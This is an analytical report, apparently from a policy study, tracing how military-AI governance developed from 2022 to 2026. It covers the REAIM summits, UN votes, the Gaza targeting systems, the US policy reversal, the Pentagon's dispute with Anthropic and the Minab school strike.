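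ChatGPT probably brought the summit more attention. A news report that Rappler carried that week said it had pushed interest in AI to an all-time high. The same report cast doubt on whether the 50 countries expected to attend would endorse even the weak statement that the Dutch and their South Korean co-hosts were drafting. In the end 57 did, including China and the United States. Public excitement about AI may have made it awkward to refuse, but the statement also required very little. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in a journal of the American Society of International Law, says the signatories promised to continue the dialogue and invited states to develop national strategies. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa still did not endorse it.

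The Dutch government also announced a global commission to work out definitions and conditions for governing military AI, and South Korea said it would host a second summit, according to Just Security. These plans gave military AI as a whole a recurring place on an international agenda, a more durable result than the agreed text. The Netherlands deserves the main credit because it acted as the policy entrepreneur, setting a date and a broad scope for the summit before the public was paying attention.

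### The Political Declaration

No public source says when American officials began writing the Political Declaration. Penn Global's *Rules of Engagement*, a profile from Horowitz's university, names him as the declaration's author. If that is right, he wrote it between April 2022, when he joined the Pentagon, and February 2023, and ChatGPT came out in the last three months of that period. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) also credits a number of people in the Defense and State Departments, as well as allies and partners. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, was one of them. Officials could have written a non-binding text from scratch and cleared it through two departments in the eleven weeks after ChatGPT's release, but that would have been quick work.

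The February version of the declaration listed twelve practices, such as rigorous testing, senior oversight of the most consequential systems and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Most of them adapt earlier Pentagon policy. For example, Steene and Jenks trace the paragraph on unintended bias to the "equitable" principle of 2020 and note that it closely resembles a NATO principle. In written answers to Breaking Defense that March, the State Department (2023) also said the declaration built on existing Pentagon policy and practice.

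The Geneva talks explain the declaration's purpose better than ChatGPT does. The United States had proposed a voluntary code of conduct there in 2021, which won little support, and in March 2022 it joined five allies in proposing a set of principles and good practices. The declaration applied a similar voluntary approach to all military AI and did not need the CCW's consensus. In the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), experts traced the motive to the Geneva talks. The State Department insisted that the declaration was "complementary to, but independent of" those talks, but in the same answers it repeated that it was "not the right time" to negotiate a treaty. It also contrasted American openness with the "opaque policies of Russia and China". The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, saw the declaration as an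 attempt to undermine efforts to get a treaty.

Rivalry and resistance to a treaty would have given the United States reason to publish such a text in early 2023 even if OpenAI had released nothing. The summit determined when the text was published and provided an audience for it.

### Two opposite effects of the war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a more plausible influence than ChatGPT because it began before any of this work became public. It changed what officials could see and what they feared, although it did not create the directive's deadline and Hoekstra did not cite it when he announced the summit.

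Before 2022, there was little evidence of autonomous weapons in combat beyond the disputed report from Libya. In Ukraine, both armies used drones and loitering munitions daily, and videos of the strikes circulated within hours. The American Society of International Law's journal article lists the robotic vehicles, drones and boats in Ukraine among the reasons why regulating military AI had become more urgent. The war was also due to be a major topic in The Hague. But as with the videos from Nagorno-Karabakh, viewers could rarely tell how much the machine had decided. Breaking Defense noted in 2022 that the American directive did not cover the Switchblade, a loitering munition the United States had sent to Ukraine, because an operator programs it to hit a specific target and can call it off.

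The fighting also gave armed forces new reasons to want autonomy. Both sides jammed the radio links between drones and their pilots, and at the 2024 event Horowitz described autonomy as one way to deal with jamming. In January 2023, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous attack drones were a "logical and inevitable next step" and that Ukraine was already researching them. A government facing a larger invading army could lose lives and territory by promising not to build such weapons.

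NATO adopted its principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021, four months before the invasion, so the war cannot explain them. In June 2022 its leaders approved a new Strategic Concept, the document that sets the alliance's priorities. In it, members commit to using new technologies responsibly, but in the same passage they promise to invest more in them to keep a military edge.

Dutch ministers took the same line. The announcement of September 2022 calls AI "essential for high-tech, future-proof armed forces" before turning to the risks of lost human control and escalation. According to the Government of the Netherlands, the defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren, said at the end of the summit that AI would allow faster and better-informed decisions, protect Dutch troops and limit casualties. A host with these views was unlikely to use the summit to seek a ban.

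In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Horowitz said the aim was to compete with China, but he pointed to Ukraine as evidence that armed forces needed weapons cheap enough to lose. The programme moved faster than any of the diplomacy and is the clearest case in 2023 of lessons from the war changing a defence ministry's plans.

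The limited evidence suggests that governments did not mainly learn to fear AI weapons from the war, since those closest to it did not move towards a treaty. Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea supported the principles that the United States proposed in March 2022. When these six governments put forward draft articles based on existing law in May 2023, Poland, which borders Ukraine, had joined them. Ukraine had endorsed the American declaration by November 2024, though it gave up little by doing so, because the declaration preserves the right to self-defence and forbids no weapon. By contrast, 33 Latin American and Caribbean governments, far from the fighting, called for urgent treaty negotiations after meeting in Costa Rica in February 2023. But many Latin American governments had wanted a ban since 2016, so distance from the war cannot be the main reason for their position.

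The war also affected who took part, since the invasion led the organisers not to invite Russia to The Hague. Russia's absence made agreement easier, because it might have objected to the Call to Action. It also meant that one of the two armies testing drones on each other every day had no say in the text.

### What surveys and newspapers show about ChatGPT

The best before-and-after evidence on officials comes from American local government. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) put the same survey questions to 524 elected officials from counties, towns and townships in May and June 2022 and to 504 a year later.

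| Agreed that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

With samples of this size, chance alone would seldom move the overall figure by more than about six percentage points, so the 18-point rise is almost certainly real. Officials also became more pessimistic about the long run. In 2022, 37 percent expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive and 35 percent negative. A year later the figures were 22 and 55 percent.

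Their views on specific policies did not change significantly. The researchers asked about fifteen, including stronger antitrust law, a tax on robots and rules to ensure that AI systems are safe and fair. ChatGPT may have persuaded officials that action was needed without changing their minds about which action to take, but the survey could easily have missed a real shift of up to about ten points on any one policy. Each respondent saw only five of the fifteen policies, chosen at random, which left about 170 answers per policy in each year. All the respondents answered the general question, so a change there was much easier to detect.

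Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out other influences during the year between the surveys. They surveyed different people each time, so they cannot say whether any individual changed their mind. Most respondents also did not expect to act on their views soon, as 57 percent thought their local government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years.

Attention to AI led to proposals in legislatures, but much less often to laws. The number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, according to figures that Hatz and colleagues cite. State legislators introduced 191 bills in 2023, of which 14 became law.

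Evidence from Sweden suggests that politicians were not leading the public debate. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) searched leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 for opinion pieces that mentioned AI. It found 318 and kept the 74 that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of these and people in industry 15. The paper counts 14 by politicians, but its breakdown by type of risk includes only 12. Nine of those 12 did not make risk a central argument, and none of the politicians wrote about long-term dangers such as human extinction. The number of articles rose noticeably from January 2023, especially articles about immediate risks such as bias.

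The sample is small, and opinion pages favour people with expertise and time to write. A minister who wants to change policy can give a speech or issue an order instead. The study therefore shows who argued in public, which may differ from who had influence in government. It also barely covers defence. The researchers mention autonomous weapons among the dangers raised, but they excluded an article on linking military and civilian research because it mentioned AI only in passing.

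Both studies make it likely that ChatGPT drew attention to AI among people who had not thought much about it before. Defence ministries were in a different position. The Pentagon had run Project Maven since 2017 and had an AI strategy from 2018, so a chatbot was less of a surprise to its officials than to local politicians. No survey asked defence officials the same questions before and after November 2022. A rise in support for regulation among local politicians does not show that defence officials' views changed too, because local politicians do not buy weapons or answer for the safety of troops.

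The defence and intelligence agencies that visibly reacted to ChatGPT were mostly interested in using it. DefenseScoop reported that the CIA was preparing to explore uses of generative AI in its operations, and that the agency running the Pentagon's computer networks planned to add the technology to an upcoming watch list. In August 2023 the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to assess and coordinate its use of such tools, with attention to their risks. ChatGPT could have prompted this work, which came after its release and dealt with the same technology, but the work had much less to do with rules on weapons.

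The UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, to discuss opportunities and risks for peace and security. ChatGPT may well have helped put the subject on the Council's agenda. The meeting produced no binding decision.

### AI safety without the armed forces

In 2023 heads of government took up "AI safety", but they mostly meant the safety of civilian models. In March the Future of Life Institute, which had helped to organise the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, published another open letter, calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

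Neither text called for limits on weapons. The signatories were worried about the next generation of general-purpose models, which a few companies were building, so they addressed those companies and the governments that might regulate them. A pause in training large models would not have stopped an army from fitting a small image-recognition program to a drone. Critics of the March letter, such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, wanted more attention to harms that AI was already causing, but they too mainly discussed civilian products. Many of the experts who had warned about autonomous weapons in 2015 were now using their public credibility to draw attention to a different problem.

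The British government took up that problem at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed a declaration on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as particular concerns and made no commitments on military use. The focus on general-purpose models largely explains the omission, but leaving out military use was also convenient. American and Chinese officials could discuss the risks of a company's chatbot without revealing anything about their own weapons, and a clause on armed forces might have kept a country from signing. Governments that wanted to talk about military AI could be referred to REAIM and the CCW, which already existed for that purpose.

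The US government used the same week to promote its Political Declaration on military AI, which no government had publicly endorsed in the eight months since The Hague. On the opening day of the Bletchley summit, the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, announced in London that 32 states had now endorsed it. This version had ten measures instead of twelve and no longer included February's clause on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. By November 2024 about 58 states had joined, among them Britain, Germany and Israel, but not China or Russia. ChatGPT's popularity had helped to create the summit, which gave American officials an occasion to announce this support, but it probably had no influence on the declaration itself.

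When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release, it excluded systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. After the release, legislators added rules for general-purpose models, but they kept the exclusion and extended it to defence and national security. Their reasons were partly legal. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, and the Act's preamble describes international law as the more suitable framework for military AI. There was no international treaty on autonomous weapons, so the exemption left the matter to the forums where governments had been unable to agree on one.

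The Act, which came into force in August 2024, still applies to some software that armies buy. If a company sells the same image-recognition system to police forces and to an army, it has to meet the Act's requirements for the product, but the army's use of it is exempt.

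## Gaza, the UN General Assembly and the change of US policy, late 2023 to 2025

On 5 October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called on governments to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Hamas attacked Israel two days later. During the war in Gaza that followed, journalists reported that the Israeli army was using AI to help choose whom and what to bomb. People still approved the strikes, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not have covered the software.

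### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call broke both main stories. On 30 November 2023 they described Habsora, or "the Gospel", which lists buildings to attack. The Conversation relays their claim that it generated targets "almost automatically" and one former intelligence officer's description of it as "a mass assassination factory". On 3 April 2024 *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) described a second system, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Human Rights Watch (2024) explains that Lavender rates people in Gaza on their suspected links to Palestinian armed groups. A third tool, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly tracked people whom Lavender had marked and alerted the army when they went home, often to their families.

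According to Fortune (2024), the report said that Lavender had marked 37,000 people and was right about 90 percent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. An analyst could catch such mistakes, but Sylvia (2025) notes that media reports describe the human check as a formality lasting less than a minute, which would leave little chance to do so.

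The *Guardian* published its own account of Lavender, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) sent the newspaper a detailed denial. The IDF said it had no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. It also said that analysts had to verify each target independently and that commanders had to weigh the expected harm to civilians in each strike. UPI (2024) reported that a spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended the software again on 7 April.

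The two accounts overlap more than the tone of the denial suggests. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the IDF do not seem to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. They dispute how the software works and how carefully people check its output. A database that combines many sources on each person could also be used to rank people, whether or not the army calls it AI. The IDF have not let outsiders examine the systems, so outsiders cannot settle the matter. Sylvia nevertheless concludes from the available information that the army used AI to find more targets faster rather than to choose them more precisely. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, reaches much the same conclusion.

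### From weapons to targeting software

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), says that diplomats mostly discussed autonomous weapons until 2023 and have since also discussed decision support systems. It cites reports from Gaza and Ukraine to illustrate why the issue is pressing.

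But the change began before the war in Gaza. The first REAIM summit and the American declaration of February 2023 already covered all military AI. The war provided the best-known example of an issue that some governments were already raising. It may also have made their wording more specific. The text that 63 governments endorsed at the REAIM summit in Seoul in September 2024, five months after the Lavender report, mentions decision support systems for combat operations.

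This attention did not reach every forum. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, a separate meeting on the safety of civilian AI, leaders did not discuss military uses, although the Lavender report had appeared only seven weeks earlier. Megivern, a commentator at the American think tank Defense Priorities, called this "the elephant in the room". The GGE in Geneva could do little because its mandate covers only lethal autonomous weapons. In 2025 its delegations were still arguing over whether such a weapon must identify, select and engage targets, or only select and engage them, and decision support software falls outside both definitions.

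The UN's texts offer little direct evidence that Gaza led governments to put military AI on the agenda. The General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons named no war. In 2025 the Dutch delegate told the First Committee that military AI had become more relevant because the technology was evolving rapidly, according to a United Nations transcript. UN Secretary-General Guterres published *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* in June 2025, after asking governments for their views. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a SIPRI chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), summarises the report at length but mentions no reference in it to a particular war. The nearest thing to one is Guterres's concern that AI could make it easier to fight in densely populated areas, which fits Gaza but also other wars.

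This silence is weak evidence that Gaza had no influence. A government that wants 160 votes for a resolution has good reason not to name a war on which those governments disagree. Many contributors to the report also worried about shorter decision times and AI that supports decisions to use force, problems that the Lavender story had made familiar.

Military AI was a new subject for most governments. Only 31 states submitted their views on it, compared with 73 for a similar report on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues infer that states have more developed positions on the weapons. In December 2025 the Assembly scheduled three days of informal exchanges on military AI for 2026, which put decision support on an official UN agenda. None of this bound any army to a new rule on targeting software. There is also no sign that the reports changed Israeli practice, since the IDF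 told the *Guardian* that its legal policy on who is a lawful target "did not change during the course of the war".

### The appeal and the first resolution

The joint appeal of October 2023 came two days before the war in Gaza began, so the war cannot have prompted it. Guterres had already proposed the same 2026 deadline in July, in his policy paper *A New Agenda for Peace*. The CCW's next review conference was also due in 2026, so diplomats already had a reason to focus on that year.

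The Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons also predates the news about Israeli software. Austria's draft is dated 12 October 2023, and the First Committee approved it at the start of November, about four weeks before the Gospel report. In the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), governments credited earlier diplomacy, including that year's conferences in the Netherlands, Costa Rica, Luxembourg, and Trinidad and Tobago, and Guterres's work on the new agenda. Guterres and Spoljaric's appeal may have won a few votes, but the Costa Rican and Caribbean conferences had already gathered support for a treaty.

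Two weeks after the committee vote, the CCW's parties responded to the appeal by telling the GGE to work until 2026 on "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) argues that the long mandate was meant to keep work from developing in the Assembly, where no state has a veto. It offers no direct proof of this motive, but the mandate seems to have had that effect. Bruun and colleagues found that the mandate made governments cautious in other forums, because many wanted to see what the GGE would produce first.

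### Three years of votes

| Resolution | Final vote | For | Against | Abstaining | What the Assembly decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241, autonomous weapons | 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | To request a report from Guterres |
| 79/62, autonomous weapons | 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | To hold consultations in New York |
| 79/239, military AI | 24 December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 | To request a report from Guterres |
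| 80/57, autonomous weapons | 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | To encourage further exchanges |
| 80/58, military AI | 1 December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | To hold informal exchanges in Geneva |
| 80/23, AI in nuclear command | 1 December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | To demand human control |

The second resolution on autonomous weapons received a record 166 votes in favour, which Human Rights Watch (2024) took as a sign that treaty negotiations were urgent. But the roll calls in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) and the UN General Assembly's record for 2023 show that support fell slightly among states that voted both times. Seventeen of the new yes votes came from states that had not voted the year before.

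- From yes to abstention: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania and Ukraine.
- From abstention to yes: Madagascar, Niger and the United Arab Emirates.
- From no to yes: Mali.
- From no to abstention: India.
- From abstention to no: North Korea.

Six of the seven governments that withdrew their support were Ukraine and NATO members on the alliance's eastern edge, the ones most exposed to the war with Russia. They may have wanted to remain free to use weapons they expected to need. Or they may have objected to the new consultations in New York, since many states preferred to leave the subject to the CCW. The votes alone do not show which motive applied, but they make it unlikely that the Lavender report, published between the two votes, produced a general shift in favour of limits on autonomous weapons.

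Comparing vote totals from different years can also mislead because attendance varies. In the First Committee, where governments vote on each text some weeks before the full Assembly does, yes votes on autonomous weapons fell from 164 in 2023 to 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. In the full Assembly, they rose from 152 to 166 and then fell to 164. Counting abstentions, between 90 and 93 percent of participating states voted yes in all six votes. Most governments had taken a position by the first vote and kept it.

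Under the 2024 resolution, 96 states sent delegates to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, the first mandated meeting on autonomous weapons at UN headquarters. Delegates could discuss police use, human rights and the spread of the weapons to armed groups, which get less time at the CCW in Geneva. Most governments still said the CCW was the right place for the subject for the time being. In the December 2025 resolution, they called on the CCW's parties to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations", but scheduled no further meeting of their own.

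The American vote changed the most that December. The United States had supported the 2024 resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI, but in 2025 it voted against both, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* and Bruun and colleagues report. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the states that moved in the same direction. On autonomous weapons, Israel moved from abstention to no, Burundi from yes to no, and Argentina from yes to abstention. On military AI, Israel and Burundi voted no and Argentina abstained, which none of the three had done a year earlier.

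Israel's votes did not change with the news from Gaza. It abstained on autonomous weapons in December 2023, weeks after the Gospel report, and again in December 2024, eight months after the Lavender report. It switched to voting no only when the United States did. India moved the other way, voting no in 2023, abstaining in 2024 and voting yes in 2025. India (2025) thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns and repeated that it considered the CCW the appropriate forum, so its change seems to owe more to the resolution's wording than to any event.

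### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the White House, they affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments had never made such a statement together before.

The Lima commitment took at least a year to prepare. The United States had already made it for its own arsenal in its nuclear policy review of October 2022, and Britain and France had made similar commitments. In November 2023 Biden and Xi met in California and agreed to start official talks on AI. Delegations from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024, and that month an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match the Western commitment. The calendar explains the timing of the Lima commitment better than any incident does. The summit was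 already scheduled, Donald Trump had won the presidential election eleven days earlier, and Biden was unlikely to have another chance to meet Xi as president. No known false alarm, accident or leak shortly before the meeting would explain the timing.

The agreed statement included no means of checking compliance, and neither government had said it planned to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. It was easier to achieve than a common position on conventional weapons because both countries share the danger of an accidental nuclear war.

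A year later the Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems that use AI. Nine states voted against, including the United States, Britain, France, Russia and Israel, and 44 abstained. Three of the nine had already accepted a version of the principle. They may have objected to the text's reference to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, or to states without such weapons telling them how to run their command systems. Their votes suggest that they preferred to make the promise in their own words, and do not show that they had abandoned the principle.

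### How an election reversed American policy

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued its most detailed rules on military and intelligence uses of AI. These rules also followed a timetable set earlier. Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, gave officials 270 days to propose a national security memorandum on AI, and Biden signed the memorandum on 24 October 2024. The order came a month before the Gospel report and five months before the Lavender report, so neither report can explain why officials wrote the memorandum.

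The memorandum directed agencies to adopt AI faster, and a framework published with it set limits. Agencies could not use AI to remove humans from the steps critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons, or to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. For other high-impact uses, they had to assess risks, test systems in realistic conditions and keep an inventory, although senior officials could grant waivers. The clause on civilian casualties addresses the kind of problem reported from Gaza. Officials may have added it for that reason, but no public drafts show when it entered the text.

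Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a paper from a Harvard study group (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), describes the replacement, Executive Order 14179, as a clear shift toward deregulation in pursuit of "global AI dominance". The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, directed officials to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI.

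| Policy before January 2025 | What the new administration did in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked it and issued Executive Order 14179 |
| National security memorandum and framework | Announced no repeal, but ordered a review of everything done under Biden's order |
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Kept it |
| Five ethical principles for military AI | Kept them |
| Votes for UN resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI | Voted against both |
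| The Pentagon's independent office for testing weapons | Cut its staff by about half, to 46 |

The administration was proud of some of the policies it inherited. In its *Explanation of vote* on military AI, the United States boasted that the "Department of War", the administration's new name for the Defense Department, had been the first in the world to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons and to adopt ethical principles for military AI. It objected to the UN as a forum, saying it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" because these would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. It still welcomed discussions outside the UN.

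Governments had decided to hold three days of informal exchanges with no power to adopt rules, so the resolution would have been hard to describe as control. The United States was concerned that such talks might lead to a "global governance regime" over American forces.

No accident, attack or technical discovery preceded the reversal. The Republican Party had promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, so it had a proposal ready before the election gave it the power to act. This fits Kingdon's account of a policy window, except that the window opened for removing safeguards. Bruun and colleagues list the change of administration among the likely reasons for the American and Israeli votes, along with geopolitical tensions and objections to the wording. The American statement leaves little doubt that the new administration's policy was the main reason for the American vote.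 The Pentagon's directive and principles, which did not depend on Biden's order, survived.

### Faster adoption or stronger safeguards

Supporters of faster adoption point to competition with China. Mishra and colleagues describe China's "intelligentization" programme and its plan to modernise its armed forces by 2035. Chinese law also compels companies to cooperate with state security bodies. If Chinese commanders can combine satellite images, intercepted messages and drone video in minutes, an American commander who must wait for a review could lose the first days of a war. Mishra and colleagues cite the Ukrainian advance on Kherson, where software that merged satellite images with classified intelligence helped Ukraine strike Russian positions precisely at long range.

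Faster adoption could also save civilians. Mishra and colleagues, who favour strong safeguards, describe systems that look for people who have just entered a target area, recognise the symbols on humanitarian sites and pause an attack if they detect a risk. If such systems work, delaying them will leave soldiers to make mistakes that the software would have prevented.

More accurate software can still lead to more mistakes in total if it produces more targets. Suppose analysts without software choose 100 targets a month and get 10 wrong. Software that halves the error rate but produces ten times as many targets would get 50 wrong out of 1,000. Whether civilians are safer depends on how the army uses the extra speed, and critics of Lavender say the IDF used it to bomb more.

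In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, reject the argument from competition. They point out that American engineers set strict safety limits for nuclear power during an arms race with the Soviet Union. One of them, Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed that the risk from nuclear power should not exceed the risks people accept in everyday life, about 100 deaths a year for every million people. Governments have set no comparable limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the companies that sell AI are therefore deciding how much risk is acceptable, and use the supposed race with China to justify accepting more.

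They also think weaker safeguards would harm the United States itself. AI fails in ways that people do not, and an adversary could exploit its weaknesses. An army that fields unreliable software quickly may end up with worse intelligence than one that waits. They therefore reject average human performance as the standard for military AI.

Their comparison with nuclear power is limited because Starr's figure was for a civilian technology that should not kill anyone, whereas a weapon is supposed to kill, and the laws of war set no numerical limit on mistaken targets. Much of their criticism concerns how AI companies and safety organisations use terms such as "safety case", rather than the rules of October 2024. They make a good case for setting a limit before buying the systems, but cite no count of failures in military use to show how much harm the missing limit has done.

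The two sides disagree mainly about how much time safeguards take and what armies gain by skipping them. The 2024 framework allowed waivers, so it would seldom have stopped a commander with an urgent need, but it also offered less protection than its list of prohibitions suggests. Error rates for systems in use would help settle the argument, but armed forces almost never publish them. One of the few public figures is the 90 percent accuracy reported for Lavender, which comes from unnamed officers, and their own army says the system does not exist in the form they described.

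## The Iran war, the Anthropic dispute and US-China talks, 2026

On 9 January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to make its AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, refused to drop two safeguards from its contract, which ruled out use in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The dispute was already public when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February. That day an American missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran.

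By June, members of Congress were proposing legal limits on military AI. Either event could have prompted the proposals, as could the annual defence budget timetable.

- 9 January: Hegseth issues the "any lawful use" order.
- February: the dispute with Anthropic becomes public.
- 28 February: the war begins, and the missile hits the school.
- March: Anthropic sues the Pentagon over its decision to label the company a security risk. The Pentagon decides to make Maven, its main AI targeting system, a lasting programme.
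- 2 to 10 June: senators introduce several bills on military AI, and a Senate committee writes parts of them into its draft of the annual defence act.
- 27 August: a federal judge rules for Anthropic.
- 16 September: witnesses warn Congress about AI targeting.
- 8 December: negotiators from both chambers publish the final draft of the defence act.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Supporters of Hegseth's order can argue that elected governments should decide how an army fights. A supplier's contract terms affect operations that its managers cannot see, and voters cannot change those terms. On this view, a company that can forbid a legal use that commanders want has taken over a small part of defence policy.

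The word "lawful" is the weak point in this argument. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote and can change. A promise to stay within the law therefore lets the Pentagon set many of its own limits. If companies may not set limits, only Congress can set limits the Pentagon cannot remove, which may be why legislators took an interest in a contract dispute.

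The government went beyond looking for another supplier and declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a step that Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Official Sees Little Chance to Revive Anthropic AI Deal* (2026) called unprecedented. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on 9 March that the company's lawsuit was an "expected reaction" and would not change the decision. Anthropic called the label part of an "unlawful campaign of retaliation", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

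The courts disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, granted the company a preliminary injunction. She found nothing in the law to support branding an American company a "potential adversary and saboteur" for disagreeing with the government (Washington Examiner, *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*, 2026). But on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation while it reviewed the case. The judges did think Anthropic would likely suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). On 27 August Lin struck the designation down, ruling that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).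 In early September Michael insisted that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). The appeals court's decision may have allowed him to say so.

These rulings concern how a government may treat a critic and do not limit what the armed forces can do with AI. The technology news site MeriTalk points out that Lin's August ruling does not require the Pentagon to keep using Anthropic's products. Michael had said in June that the department was about two-thirds of the way through replacing them. The Pentagon also carried on without Google after the company's staff protested in 2018. In both cases, a supplier's objection changed who supplied the software but had little effect on how the armed forces used it.

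### What is known about Minab

A Tomahawk missile killed at least 168 people at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school. More than 100 of them were under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The school was less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. A target file that still treated the school as part of the base would have been at least ten years out of date.

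AI's role in the strike is much less clear. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, write that an algorithm reportedly identified the target and that human oversight failed to catch the error. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that quote American officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

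All of this could be true, but the failures are different. An algorithm might have misclassified the school as a military building from recent images. Or it might have passed on an entry that an analyst had made before the wall went up. In that case, a paper list would have contained the same mistake, and the software would have contributed mainly by speeding up the work and leaving people less time to notice it.

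The speed of the strikes is relatively well documented. Newsweek reported that Maven, which the software company Palantir now supplies, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This average does not measure how long anyone spent on a particular target, because many analysts work at the same time and planners may have prepared lists before the war. But people still had to check more than 1,000 targets, and the usefulness of their approval depends on how they checked them.

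Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, so outsiders cannot test Palantir's defence or the accusations. Cole and Wilkinson report that the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a potential war crime. Armies have to verify their targets whatever tools they use, so this finding about the attack's legality would not settle whether the software, the data or the officers were to blame.

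Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the school strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026). In the contract dispute, Anthropic had refused only two uses, fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. If Claude helped to propose targets that officers then approved, Anthropic's terms allowed that use, so the Pentagon could have accepted both safeguards and still have hit the school.

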